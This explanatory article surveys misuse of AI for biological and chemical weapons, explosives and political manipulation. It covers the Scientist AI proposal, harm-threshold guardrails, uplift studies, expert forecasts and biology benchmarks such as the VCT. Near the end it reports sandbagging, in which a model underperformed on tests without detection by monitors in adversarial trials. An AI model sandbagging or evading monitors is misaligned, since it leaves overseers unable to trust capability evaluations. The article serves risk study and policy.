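# Misuse of AI that explains and predicts: biological and chemical weapons, explosives and political manipulation

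## How a system that only answers questions can still be misused

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It differs from an accident, in which a system fails at a task its user wanted done, and from loss of control, in which a system pursues aims that nobody chose for it. Misuse requires no flaw in the system. A program that only answers questions can explain how a disease spreads, predict which message will sway a group of voters, or propose the structure of a new molecule, and a person who means harm can act on the answer. The harms discussed most often are biological and chemical weapons, explosives, and large-scale political manipulation.

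All such answers come from *theory generation*, the ability to explain how something works and to derive predictions and designs from that explanation. Medicine and engineering depend on the same ability, so a developer cannot remove it from a system without removing most of the system's value.

### One model of the world, several uses

Suppose that it rains on 20 per cent of nights, that a timer runs a lawn sprinkler on 30 per cent of nights whatever the weather, and that either is enough to wet the grass. Those facts make up a small theory of the lawn, from which it follows that the grass will be wet on 44 per cent of mornings (1 − 0.8 × 0.7).

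Someone who finds the grass wet can use the theory to explain why. It rained before 45 per cent of wet mornings (0.20 ÷ 0.44), so the sprinkler alone is a slightly better guess. Someone about to disconnect the sprinkler's timer can use the theory to predict that wet mornings will drop from 44 to 20 per cent. Someone who wants a wet lawn on 60 per cent of mornings can use it to design a schedule, which is to run the sprinkler on half of all nights. The theory also provides an experiment for telling the causes apart, which is to check whether the pavement beyond the sprinkler's reach is wet.

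The theory stayed the same while the question changed, and the person asking supplied the purpose. But designing something takes a better theory than explaining something, because a design often involves conditions that nobody has observed. A theory that explains every past morning can still be wrong about a new sprinkler. Skill at explaining is therefore only weak evidence of skill at designing.

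### Answering, acting and the Scientist AI

In computer science, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, the range of actions open to the system, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, but a climate model has no goal. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads this work, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that such a model "doesn't care if the answer makes us do something stupid".

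The line between systems that answer questions and systems that act is less firm than the definitions suggest. A program that only rates chess moves is in effect playing chess if someone always makes its top-rated move. Bengio and colleagues accept that answers affect the world through the people who read them, and that an election forecast could change the result if enough voters trusted it.

Their proposal, the Scientist AI, is a system that explains and predicts without goals of its own. It has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could account for the data, in the form of causes and effects, and gives each a weight. The weight multiplies how well the theory fits the data by how simple it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. An *inference machine* then takes a question and a candidate answer and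 computes the probability that the answer is true, averaging over all the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The system averages the predictions of competing theories instead of settling on one, which keeps its uncertainty explicit. Suppose two theories fit the evidence on a new drug equally well, but one gives a 2 per cent chance of serious harm and the other 60 per cent. The system outputs 31 per cent. No computer can add up every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with wet grass. Predicting wet grass from rain is easy, but inferring rain from wet grass means weighing every other possible cause, including ones not mentioned in the question.

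The system answers each query with no memory of earlier ones. It is trained on a fixed body of data, and the training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. When a scientific question needs new evidence, the system proposes the experiments likely to narrow down the theories most, and people carry them out.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on an online forum, doubts that this is enough. It argues that a system that never acts cannot reliably tell causes from correlations and will fall behind rivals that explore for themselves. Bengio answers this objection in the interview with 80,000 Hours by saying that the training data can include records of what other agents did and what happened next. If the critic is right, a Scientist AI would be worse at science and also less useful to someone who wanted to misuse it.

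The Scientist AI is still a research programme. Bengio runs it at LawZero, a non-profit he founded, and described its near-term work as training small models and adapting an existing larger one. Chatbots already on the market also generate theories, but they lack the Scientist AI's separate parts and careful probabilities. The proposal is a useful limiting case for studying misuse because, if the system works as intended, any harmful aims come from people.

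### The user's goals stay in place

Bengio and his co-authors themselves wrote in 2025 that a user could exploit the system for "designing bioweapons, optimizing explosive devices, or developing persuasive narratives" meant to manipulate large numbers of people. They also list tailored election propaganda, incitement to unrest, and models of voter behaviour that help a government suppress its opponents. A user could also build an agent around the system by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers. The forum post describes an innocent variant, in which somebody asks how to cure cancer and the system answers with a plan that includes building an agent to do it.

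LawZero has since made a more mathematical case for the design. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove, under stated assumptions, that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor whose own errors combine to cause serious harm. Their argument does not cover people who deploy an honest predictor for harmful ends. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes a system that predicts "without pursuing goals of its own", which leaves open the possibility that it could serve a user's harmful goals. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee does not cover use "by bad people".

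Honesty may even make a system more useful to an attacker. A chatbot that flatters its users or invents facts can lead an attacker to waste effort on a plan that won't work, while a system with accurate probabilities would show which ideas are likely to fail. The argument for honesty applies no matter who is asking, so an attacker could rely on the system's answers as much as a doctor could.

The proposed remedy is a guardrail in which the system also estimates the harm an answer could do, and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. Under the rule in the 2026 paper, the system computes the log-odds of a specified harm H if it releases the answer, subtracts the log-odds of H if it withholds it, and gives no prediction when the difference reaches a threshold α. Suppose the chance of H is one in a million if the system withholds the answer and one in 100,000 if it releases it. The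 difference is about 2.3, so the system would withhold the answer at a threshold of 2 but release it at a threshold of 3. A separate limit applies to the combined effect of everything the system releases. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the thresholds are for society to choose and may vary with the kind of harm.

This rule cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker if both send the same words. Better mathematics will not fix this, because the estimate depends on what the system can tell about the person asking. If one asker in 100,000 means harm, the estimate averages over all of them, and no value of α separates that one from the rest. Extra information about users can help separate them, so trusted access reserves sensitive capabilities for people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also makes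 a theoretical objection, that a Scientist AI cannot reliably block every harmful request sent to a more powerful system. Bengio and colleagues had already required that a guardrail be at least as capable as the system it guards.

Whoever controls the system can also remove its guardrail. When Bengio founded LawZero, he listed intentional misuse among the dangers that its research should help reduce (*Introducing LawZero*). By January 2026 he was warning that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero had appointed a board partly because of that risk (Fortune, 2026). Later that year he said that a dictatorship built on AI was probably more likely than loss of control, since he now saw a technical path to preventing loss of control. The 2025 paper had already concluded that technical measures alone would not be enough, and called for legislation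 and treaties.

### Uplift, dual use and who is asking

The guardrail compares giving an answer with giving none. Research on misuse similarly measures *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the best other resources, usually the internet. The baseline matters because a chatbot that recites a chemistry textbook may look alarming but provide no uplift, since the person could get the same textbook from a library.

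Uplift can be expressed as a difference or a ratio, and the two can give very different impressions. If 8 people in 100 complete a task using the internet and 12 in 100 complete it with AI, the uplift is four percentage points, or a 50% increase. When almost nobody succeeds without AI, a few extra successes produce a large ratio. If nobody in either group succeeds, the measured uplift on the whole task is zero, even if the AI users got further before they failed.

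Knowledge or a tool is *dual-use* when it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. An explanation of how a virus enters a cell helps drug developers, but it might also help someone who wants to cause disease. Research on why people change their minds can improve a vaccination campaign or a disinformation campaign. Banning whole subjects because they are dual-use does a lot of harm, since nearly everyone refused has a legitimate purpose.

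How much an answer helps a wrongdoer depends on what the wrongdoer lacks. A lone person usually has little money, no colleagues and no laboratory, and may be a *novice*, someone without training in the relevant field. For such a person, a system that explains patiently at any hour replaces a teacher, but not equipment or practice. A group can pool money and divide the work, and may recruit an *expert*, someone with doctoral-level or equivalent experience. Companies for hire matter mostly in political manipulation, where they sell campaigns to clients. They already know how to run these campaigns, so AI mainly lowers their wage bill. A state can employ specialists and run its own laboratories and broadcasters, so ordinary technical advice adds little. It gains from AI mainly when the system can do things its specialists can't, or does their work much faster.

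### Easier harms and worse harms

These differences between actors correspond to two separate dangers. AI can lower the skill needed for a harm that experts could already cause, or it can increase the worst harm anyone can cause. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill for a known kind of attack. If AI raises that number to 10,000, the worst single attack is no worse than before, but ten times as many people might attempt one. If the number stays at 1,000 but AI enables those people to design something more destructive than any known weapon, the danger grows because they could cause more harm.

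Researchers test whether AI lowers the skill barrier by comparing novices who have AI with novices who do not. To test whether it raises the ceiling on what experts can do, they have to find out whether experts with AI get past the existing state of the art, and the relevant systems may not be chatbots. A biological design tool, a specialised model that learns from biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes, can be nearly useless to a novice but very useful to a trained scientist. A trial in which novices gain nothing therefore does not show that experts would gain nothing.

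AI reduces the skill needed for political manipulation when it lets an operator produce fluent propaganda in a language they do not speak. It would also extend what even the most skilled campaigns can do if it persuaded better than the best human campaigner, or held a separate, tailored conversation with each of several million voters.

### Weapons need materials, manipulation needs an audience

The 2025 paper mentions bioweapons, explosives and manipulation in a single sentence because the same ability is useful for all three. A system that can model how a pathogen, a chemical reaction or an electorate behaves can help someone who wants to interfere with it. The cases differ in what happens after the system answers.

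To build a weapon, someone with a correct explanation still needs equipment, materials that may be hard to buy, and manual skills that people learn by practice and seldom write down. They can fail or get caught at each stage, so analysts often estimate the risk as a chain of steps. A bomb injures people near it, while an infectious agent can spread from person to person far beyond the place of release. Even a little help with biological weapons therefore worries researchers more than the same amount of help with explosives.

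In political manipulation, the text is already the finished product, and it can be copied almost for free. Writing a million posts is now easy, but most of them may reach no one. The difficulty is getting people to see a message, pay attention to it, believe it and behave differently as a result, when it competes with everything else on their screens.

Researchers can study persuasion more directly than they can study help with weapons. No ethical study can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers rely on stand-ins: examination questions for the AI system, harmless tasks in a wet lab (a laboratory for physical biological or chemical work), and forecasters' judgement. To study persuasion, they can have people talk to a chatbot and record their opinions before and after, although volunteers paid to finish a conversation are unusually attentive. AI companies can search their own records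 for suspicious use, which outsiders cannot do, and they decide what to publish. Investigations of real plots and real influence operations (organised, usually deceptive efforts to shift opinion or political behaviour) provide the most direct evidence of harm, but they arrive late and cover only the cases somebody noticed.

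## Arguments and expert forecasts about the size of the risk

Most estimates of how much AI adds to the danger rely on multiplying the number of people who attempt an attack by the chance that any one of them completes every stage from intent to harm. This gives the expected number of successful attacks, and multiplying that by the average damage of a successful attack gives the expected harm. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson set out a version for biology in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), where they treat an attack as a chain of steps and examine what kind of attacker is most likely to complete it.

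### When help at one stage matters

In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a plot with four stages, A to D, and nine in ten of those who reach each stage fail there. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1. The other rows of the table use different chances, also invented.

| Chance at A | Chance at B | Chance at C | Chance at D | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
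| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 12.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.1 |

Raising the chance of getting through stage A fivefold multiplies the total by five, as would the same gain at any other stage. Gains at different stages multiply together, so fivefold gains at three stages multiply the total by 125. In the last row, everyone gets through A, B and C, but only one person in 10,000 gets through D, and the total is no higher than in the first row. A very hard stage that AI doesn't make easier therefore caps the risk, however much AI helps with the other stages. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who can succeed.

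The multiplication also assumes that people who pass one stage are no more likely than others to pass the next. This is rarely true, so an estimate built from averages can be much too low even when every average is right. Suppose half of the 1,000 have no chance at any stage and the other half have a 20 per cent chance at each. The average chance across all 1,000 is still 10 per cent at every stage, but the expected number of successes is 0.8 instead of 0.1, because everyone who passes the first stage comes from the capable half.

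### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that the main obstacle to developing biological weapons has been *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. Her evidence comes from past weapons programmes. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that had to produce an anthrax weapon designed by a Soviet institute in Russia. The plant received detailed protocols and samples but took five years to make the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work beside them, and they needed three years of further experiments to adapt the process to local conditions.

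Some of this knowledge is held collectively by a team that has worked together for years, with no member having all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Covert programmes have particular trouble building it because most start with little relevant expertise and their secrecy measures make it harder for their own people to learn. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of a podcast with her, expertise in the civilian uses of biological agents does not transfer easily to weapons either. She also notes that analysts have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would let untrained people make such weapons.

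Unlike a written protocol, a chatbot lets a user describe what went wrong and ask what to try next. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They identify what makes technical projects succeed, partly from the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, and argue that language models can describe those elements. After long exchanges with three models from 2024, they conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, takes a middle position, concluding that AI can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. It cites a test in which one model beat 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting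 virology experiments.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes the coaching argument. She told the Economist, in *Bio hazards* (2026), that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. AI-generated protocols have contained critical errors that only an expert would notice. She adds that even with flawless instructions, users would still have to acquire the manual skill and adapt the work to their particular laboratory.

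Much of the dispute is about how much of the skill people can put into words, and neither side's evidence settles it. Brent and McKelvey examined what models can explain, but did not show that a person can carry out the explanation. The Soviet plants were state-run industrial sites, so a small group with a narrower aim may not face the same difficulties. A more direct test is to have beginners do the physical work. The non-profit Active Site ran the first randomised trial of this kind in 2025, and found that beginners with chatbots completed the core tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet.

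### How thin the evidence was

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) concluded that published research did not justify the attention that governments and AI companies were giving to biological risk. They looked for a sound account of how AI would raise the risk and a reliable way to test that account. They found four relevant studies of chatbots. The earliest gave students chatbots but had no comparison group with only the internet. Two later studies, with 45 and 100 participants, had such a group and found no statistically significant benefit from chatbots. The fourth, by an AI company, reported "minor uplift" but gave too little detail for outsiders to assess it. None of the four examined whether better information leads to success at the later, physical stages.

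They were also sceptical about biological design tools, whose predictions researchers have found hard to use outside simulations. They mainly recommended studying every step from idea to harm, instead of treating a model's knowledge of biology as a measure of danger. They also thought models built for biology deserved more attention than general chatbots.

The critique was strongest against confident claims of danger. It gives less support to the conclusion that chatbots added no meaningful risk, because small studies can miss real effects. A study with 25 people in each group would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a later company study in which a model without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-in tasks.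 The complaint about the rest of the chain has held up better. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly argues that company tests arguably fail to measure the physical bottlenecks that sceptics care about most.

### Novices, experts and people in between

If tacit knowledge is the obstacle, AI should most help people who already have some of it. This has led to a dispute over whom to worry about.

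The case for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. Bioterrorism has been rare and mostly ineffective, which the forum essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes largely to the limits of technology. The essay argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. On this view, even a small improvement in the average person's chances of causing one matters, because it applies to millions of people.

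Experts are fewer than novices, but they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they can benefit from a better model sooner. A developer who waits for novices to succeed in trials before tightening safeguards might therefore act late. Experts have also carried out attacks. The FBI, for example, attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

Sandberg and Nelson's model shows why the number of steps matters so much. They assume that a few actors have a great deal of power and most have little, and that the chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. When there are many steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

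A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 1,000 novices make an attempt for every expert, and an expert has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step while a novice has a 30 per cent chance. Each step then triples the expert's advantage. If the plot has four steps, novices account for about 12 successes for every one by an expert. With seven steps, experts account for about twice as many successes as novices, and with ten steps, about 59 times as many.

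If AI raised the novice's chance at each step from 30 to 45 per cent and did nothing for experts, the two groups would become about equally dangerous in the ten-step plot. A single novice's chance of finishing would rise 58-fold, though only to about one in 3,000. Perfect help with just one of the ten steps would have raised it 3.3-fold. Moderate help with every step could therefore add more risk than perfect help with one, provided that no step remains impossible for the novice.

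People with partial training raise both worries. Nelson, who now directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told the Economist that she is particularly concerned about people with some expertise. Science graduates fit that description. They far outnumber laboratory biologists, and they know enough to follow advice and catch some mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* treats the question as unresolved.

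### Whether more propaganda means more influence

Political manipulation also takes several steps, but producing the content is an early one, and AI has made it cheap. The *International AI Safety Report* quotes an assessment that generative AI gave people running influence operations "a low-cost option to create inauthentic content" and let them work at greater scale. Those who expect this to change politics argue that a large enough drop in cost makes new kinds of campaigns possible, such as sending a separate message to every voter, which nobody could previously afford.

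Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued against this in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They wrote that false and misleading content was already plentiful, but most people saw little of it. The small group who consumed a lot of it sought it out, often because they distrusted institutions or held strong partisan views, and had no shortage of it. More realistic fakes would change little, because propagandists could already make convincing ones and often succeeded with crude ones. A language model does not by itself supply the personal data needed to tailor messages well, and a tailored message still has to reach its target.

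The disagreement is about how posts reach people. If a voter read 50 posts a day, picked at random from a pool in which one in 1,000 was propaganda, the voter would see a piece of propaganda about once every 20 days. If the supply of propaganda grew a hundredfold, the voter would see four or five pieces a day. But people mostly see posts from accounts they follow and posts that others have already liked or shared. If the new material attracts neither followers nor reactions, the voter may see hardly any more propaganda than before.

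Content that is easy to produce can get around part of this limit. A network of fake accounts can like and repeat its own messages, which makes them look popular and may cause a platform's software to show them more widely. Chatbots raise a different problem for the demand argument. People who consult a chatbot are already paying attention to it, and it can respond to each person's doubts. Whoever controls a widely used assistant would not need to compete for an audience as a propagandist on social media does.

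The demand argument is therefore strongest against the fear that huge numbers of generated posts will overwhelm public debate, and weaker against persuasion in a conversation that the voter began. Experiments can measure how such a conversation changes opinions, but not how many voters would have one outside a study. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that researchers have too little evidence about manipulation under realistic conditions, including the role of the systems that distribute content. It says the risk could rise sharply as developers train more persuasive systems and people come to depend on them, or could level off as real-world complications limit their effect.

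### Putting numbers on biological risk

For biological weapons, several groups have tried to estimate the steps in the chain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models an epidemic started by one person or a very small group, using six parameters: the number of people of a given type, the share who have the laboratory skill, the share the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. He estimates these from past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey.

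He then asks what would change if AI could coach people in laboratory work and in planning an attack. In that scenario, the share of laboratory-biology PhDs with the necessary skill rises from about 20 to 40 per cent. Among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, who outnumber those PhDs by roughly 130 to 1 worldwide, it rises from about 1 to 11 per cent. Across all groups, the number of people able to make a virus and avoid being stopped grows from 89,000 to 981,000.

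The yearly probability of an epidemic rises less, from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, partly because Righetti thinks a graduate is five to ten times less likely than a laboratory PhD to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90 per cent range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000, so the model is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for giving a reliable estimate. Six experts and five *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work and supplied their own inputs. Their median probabilities were lower, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

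In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They also asked how the answer would change under thirteen scenarios about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, the median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If those yearly rates held for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 per cent and 14 per cent respectively.

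The panel also estimated the effect of safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent. The estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent if developers kept the most advanced models closed and hardened them against misuse, and if major economies also required sellers of DNA and RNA to check what customers order and who they are (synthesis screening). By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This assumes that the safeguards work broadly as intended, and nobody has measured their actual effect.

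Most of the panel expected AI to reach the troubleshooting milestone after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the non-profit SecureBio found that an OpenAI model had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk close to 1.5 per cent. Yet when the institute later surveyed a different panel, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The new panel may have given the test less weight. Or people may react more strongly to a dramatic advance when they are asked to imagine it on its own than when it happens alongside other changes.

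### How the forecasters did on a question with an answer

Parry, Williams and colleagues reported the second survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026). It had an advantage over the first because it asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of the Active Site trial before anyone outside the project knew it.

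| Median forecast of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help, but it made no significant difference. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. They seem to have overrated novices more than they overrated AI, since they expected nearly a third to succeed with the internet alone. The groups were so small that the differences between them could be due to chance, but they fit an earlier pattern. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters mostly gave lower estimates of biological risks than 80 experts did. The choice of panel can therefore change the estimate even when the evidence is the same.

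After learning the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the risk in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Such a small change is reasonable if a trial of novices bears on only part of the risk, and the question also covered laboratory accidents. The forecasters said a much larger effect would move them more, with their median rising to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. Their estimate would then rise less than fivefold despite a fivefold gain in laboratory success, which implies that they see other stages of an attack, or other causes of outbreaks, as important.

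The medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial result, so some of the agreement may have come from people moving towards the group's view.

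The estimates also support each other less than their similar size suggests, because Righetti built the six-parameter model, drew on a forecasting survey for it, and helped write the 2025 study. He points out that two analysts who used similar models of nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions.

Surveys of this kind are good at showing which assumptions divide people and what evidence would change their minds. It is much harder to check whether anyone's estimate of the probability of an epidemic is right. The chance of ten years without an epidemic would be 97 per cent if the true risk were 0.3 per cent a year and 86 per cent if it were 1.5 per cent, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

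*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop where researchers discussed who should make such judgements. They rated specialists' estimates as the most valid but noted that specialists are scarce, and they left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI capability helps at a particular step of an attack. They also discussed using language models to simulate experts, after studies found that simulated estimates correlate closely with those of human experts or with known answers. But a simulation that accurately copied the human panel that forecast the Active Site trial would have repeated its wrong prediction that chatbots would help novices.

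## Tests of what AI systems know and can design in biology and chemistry

The troubleshooting milestone that most forecasters expected after 2030 was measured with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many AI models. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat and endanger nobody, so most published figures on AI and biological weapons come from them. Other researchers have had AI systems design molecules and even whole viruses.

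### How a knowledge benchmark works

Specialists build a benchmark by writing questions, agreeing on the answers and trying to keep both off the internet, since a model trained on the answers could recite them. *BioTIER* (2026) presents its own benchmark and describes several earlier ones. WMDP-Bio consists of expert-written questions about hazardous biology, and researchers have widely used it as an indirect measure of how much a model could help someone with bad intentions. GPQA has about 105 graduate-level biology questions that people cannot easily answer by searching the web.

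The scoring rule affects the results as much as the questions do. When a question has four options and one right answer, a guesser scores 25 per cent on average. SecureBio, which builds several of the best-known tests, also uses questions where the model must select every correct answer, and open questions that graders mark against a rubric, a list of points a good answer should contain. If a select-all question has five statements, any of which may be true, a guesser gets it right once in 32 tries on average. Someone who judges each statement correctly three times in four will get 24 per cent right (0.75⁵), and someone who is right nine times in ten will get 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Under this rule, a fairly small difference in knowledge can more than double the score.

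A model's score is hard to interpret without human scores on the same test, so researchers recruit experts to provide a baseline. For one of the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers had 12 biologists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience answer 52 questions. The researchers used the 80th percentile of the experts' scores as the baseline, which with 12 people depends on the results of two or three of them. On another test, of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the 80th-percentile expert scored 54 per cent. For a third test, they used the answer that most experts chose, which was right 80 per cent of the time. A model can therefore beat the average expert and still do worse than the best experts or a panel that pools its answers.

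### The Virology Capabilities Test and later scores

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories and include images. A model gets a mark only if it picks out all the correct statements. Virologists who answered questions from their own specialties, with access to the internet, averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model beat 94 per cent of the expert virologists, though it still got more than half the questions wrong.

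Epoch AI considers the VCT much more informative about real risk than WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge with textbook-style questions, or LAB-Bench, which draws on published information about biology in general. The VCT was designed to cover the tacit knowledge that sceptics say models lack, but it can cover only what can be put into a question, which excludes manual skill.

Other tests support the VCT result. Lennart Justen compared 27 models on eight biology benchmarks in 2025 and found that the best ones matched or beat experts on several, including tests of laboratory protocols and general biological knowledge. In November 2025 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a broad survey of models' performance on biology and chemistry tests, which, according to *BioTIER*, found that leading models had substantial expertise with dual-use applications. On SecureBio's public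 dashboard, which covers more than three years of models from nine companies, the leading models score above the expert baselines and scores are still rising.

On the VCT itself, however, the newest models score close together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 58 per cent. The company's earlier models Mythos 5 and Opus 5 scored 59 and 55 per cent. Before Anthropic's recent update to the software that runs the test, Opus 5 had scored 59 per cent and Mythos 5 only 56. Since the update reversed their order, gaps of three or four points between models are weak evidence of a difference in ability. The gap between any of these models and the average virologist is about ten times as large.

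Anthropic also sets two longer virology tasks, in which a model must plan a complex process from beginning to end. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1 on these, above the 0.80 that the company treats as notable. Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce a known weapon. The company was not confident of this, but applies the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

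### When a test stops measuring progress

A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading models all score so well that their scores no longer show which is better. This can happen well below 100 per cent, because some questions are ambiguous and some official answers are wrong. Justen found that scores on several older benchmarks had levelled off in this way.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied saturation with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

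P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. How much a question reveals about a model's ability is proportional to P × (1 − P). That product is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of being right and about 0.01 when it is 99 per cent likely to be right, so the harder question is about 25 times as informative.

Ellison and colleagues at RAND found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. Some difficult tasks still do, and recent gains have been concentrated in these tasks, which researchers also think matter most for real-world risk. An overall average can hide such gains. Suppose every model answers the same 90 of 100 questions correctly. If an older model also answers two of the ten harder questions and a new one answers four, the overall score rises only from 92 to 94, although the number of harder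 questions answered correctly has doubled.

*LifeSciBench*, a harder test published by OpenAI, has 750 tasks modelled on the work of professional life scientists, each with a rubric written by experts. GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, did best of the five models tested, passing 36.1 per cent of the tasks. There were 171 tasks that no model passed. Models that outscore virologists on difficult laboratory questions can therefore still fail at much of a scientist's ordinary work. Most of the tasks are about useful research, though, so the pass rate is not a direct measure of danger.

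### Why a low score can mislead

A model may score badly because it refuses to answer. On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the experts in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* scored about 20 per cent, while OpenAI's released models scored about zero because they always refused. The models' score measures their safeguards rather than their knowledge. To measure knowledge, developers test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse. Anthropic used such a version for several of its biology tests and found that even this version occasionally refused or did worse than it should have. The company thinks the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

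A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests without the company's monitors detecting it. This happened in adversarial trials in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag. Anthropic says its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging.

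A high score on questions that are new to a model is stronger evidence that it has a dangerous ability than a low score is that it lacks one. A high score is hard to get without the relevant knowledge, but a low score may result from ignorance, refusal, concealment or testers who did not know how to get the best from the model.

### Designing instead of answering

Evidence that AI can design harmful things, as well as answer questions about them, predates the current chatbots. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, prepared an exercise for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological arms control. They used a drug-discovery model that normally helped them avoid toxic molecules to look for toxic ones, and in six hours it proposed about 40,000. The exercise showed that a tool for protecting patients could be turned to the opposite purpose quickly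 and cheaply. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones remained a prediction. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in its Japanese edition, still gives the exercise as a leading example of the danger.

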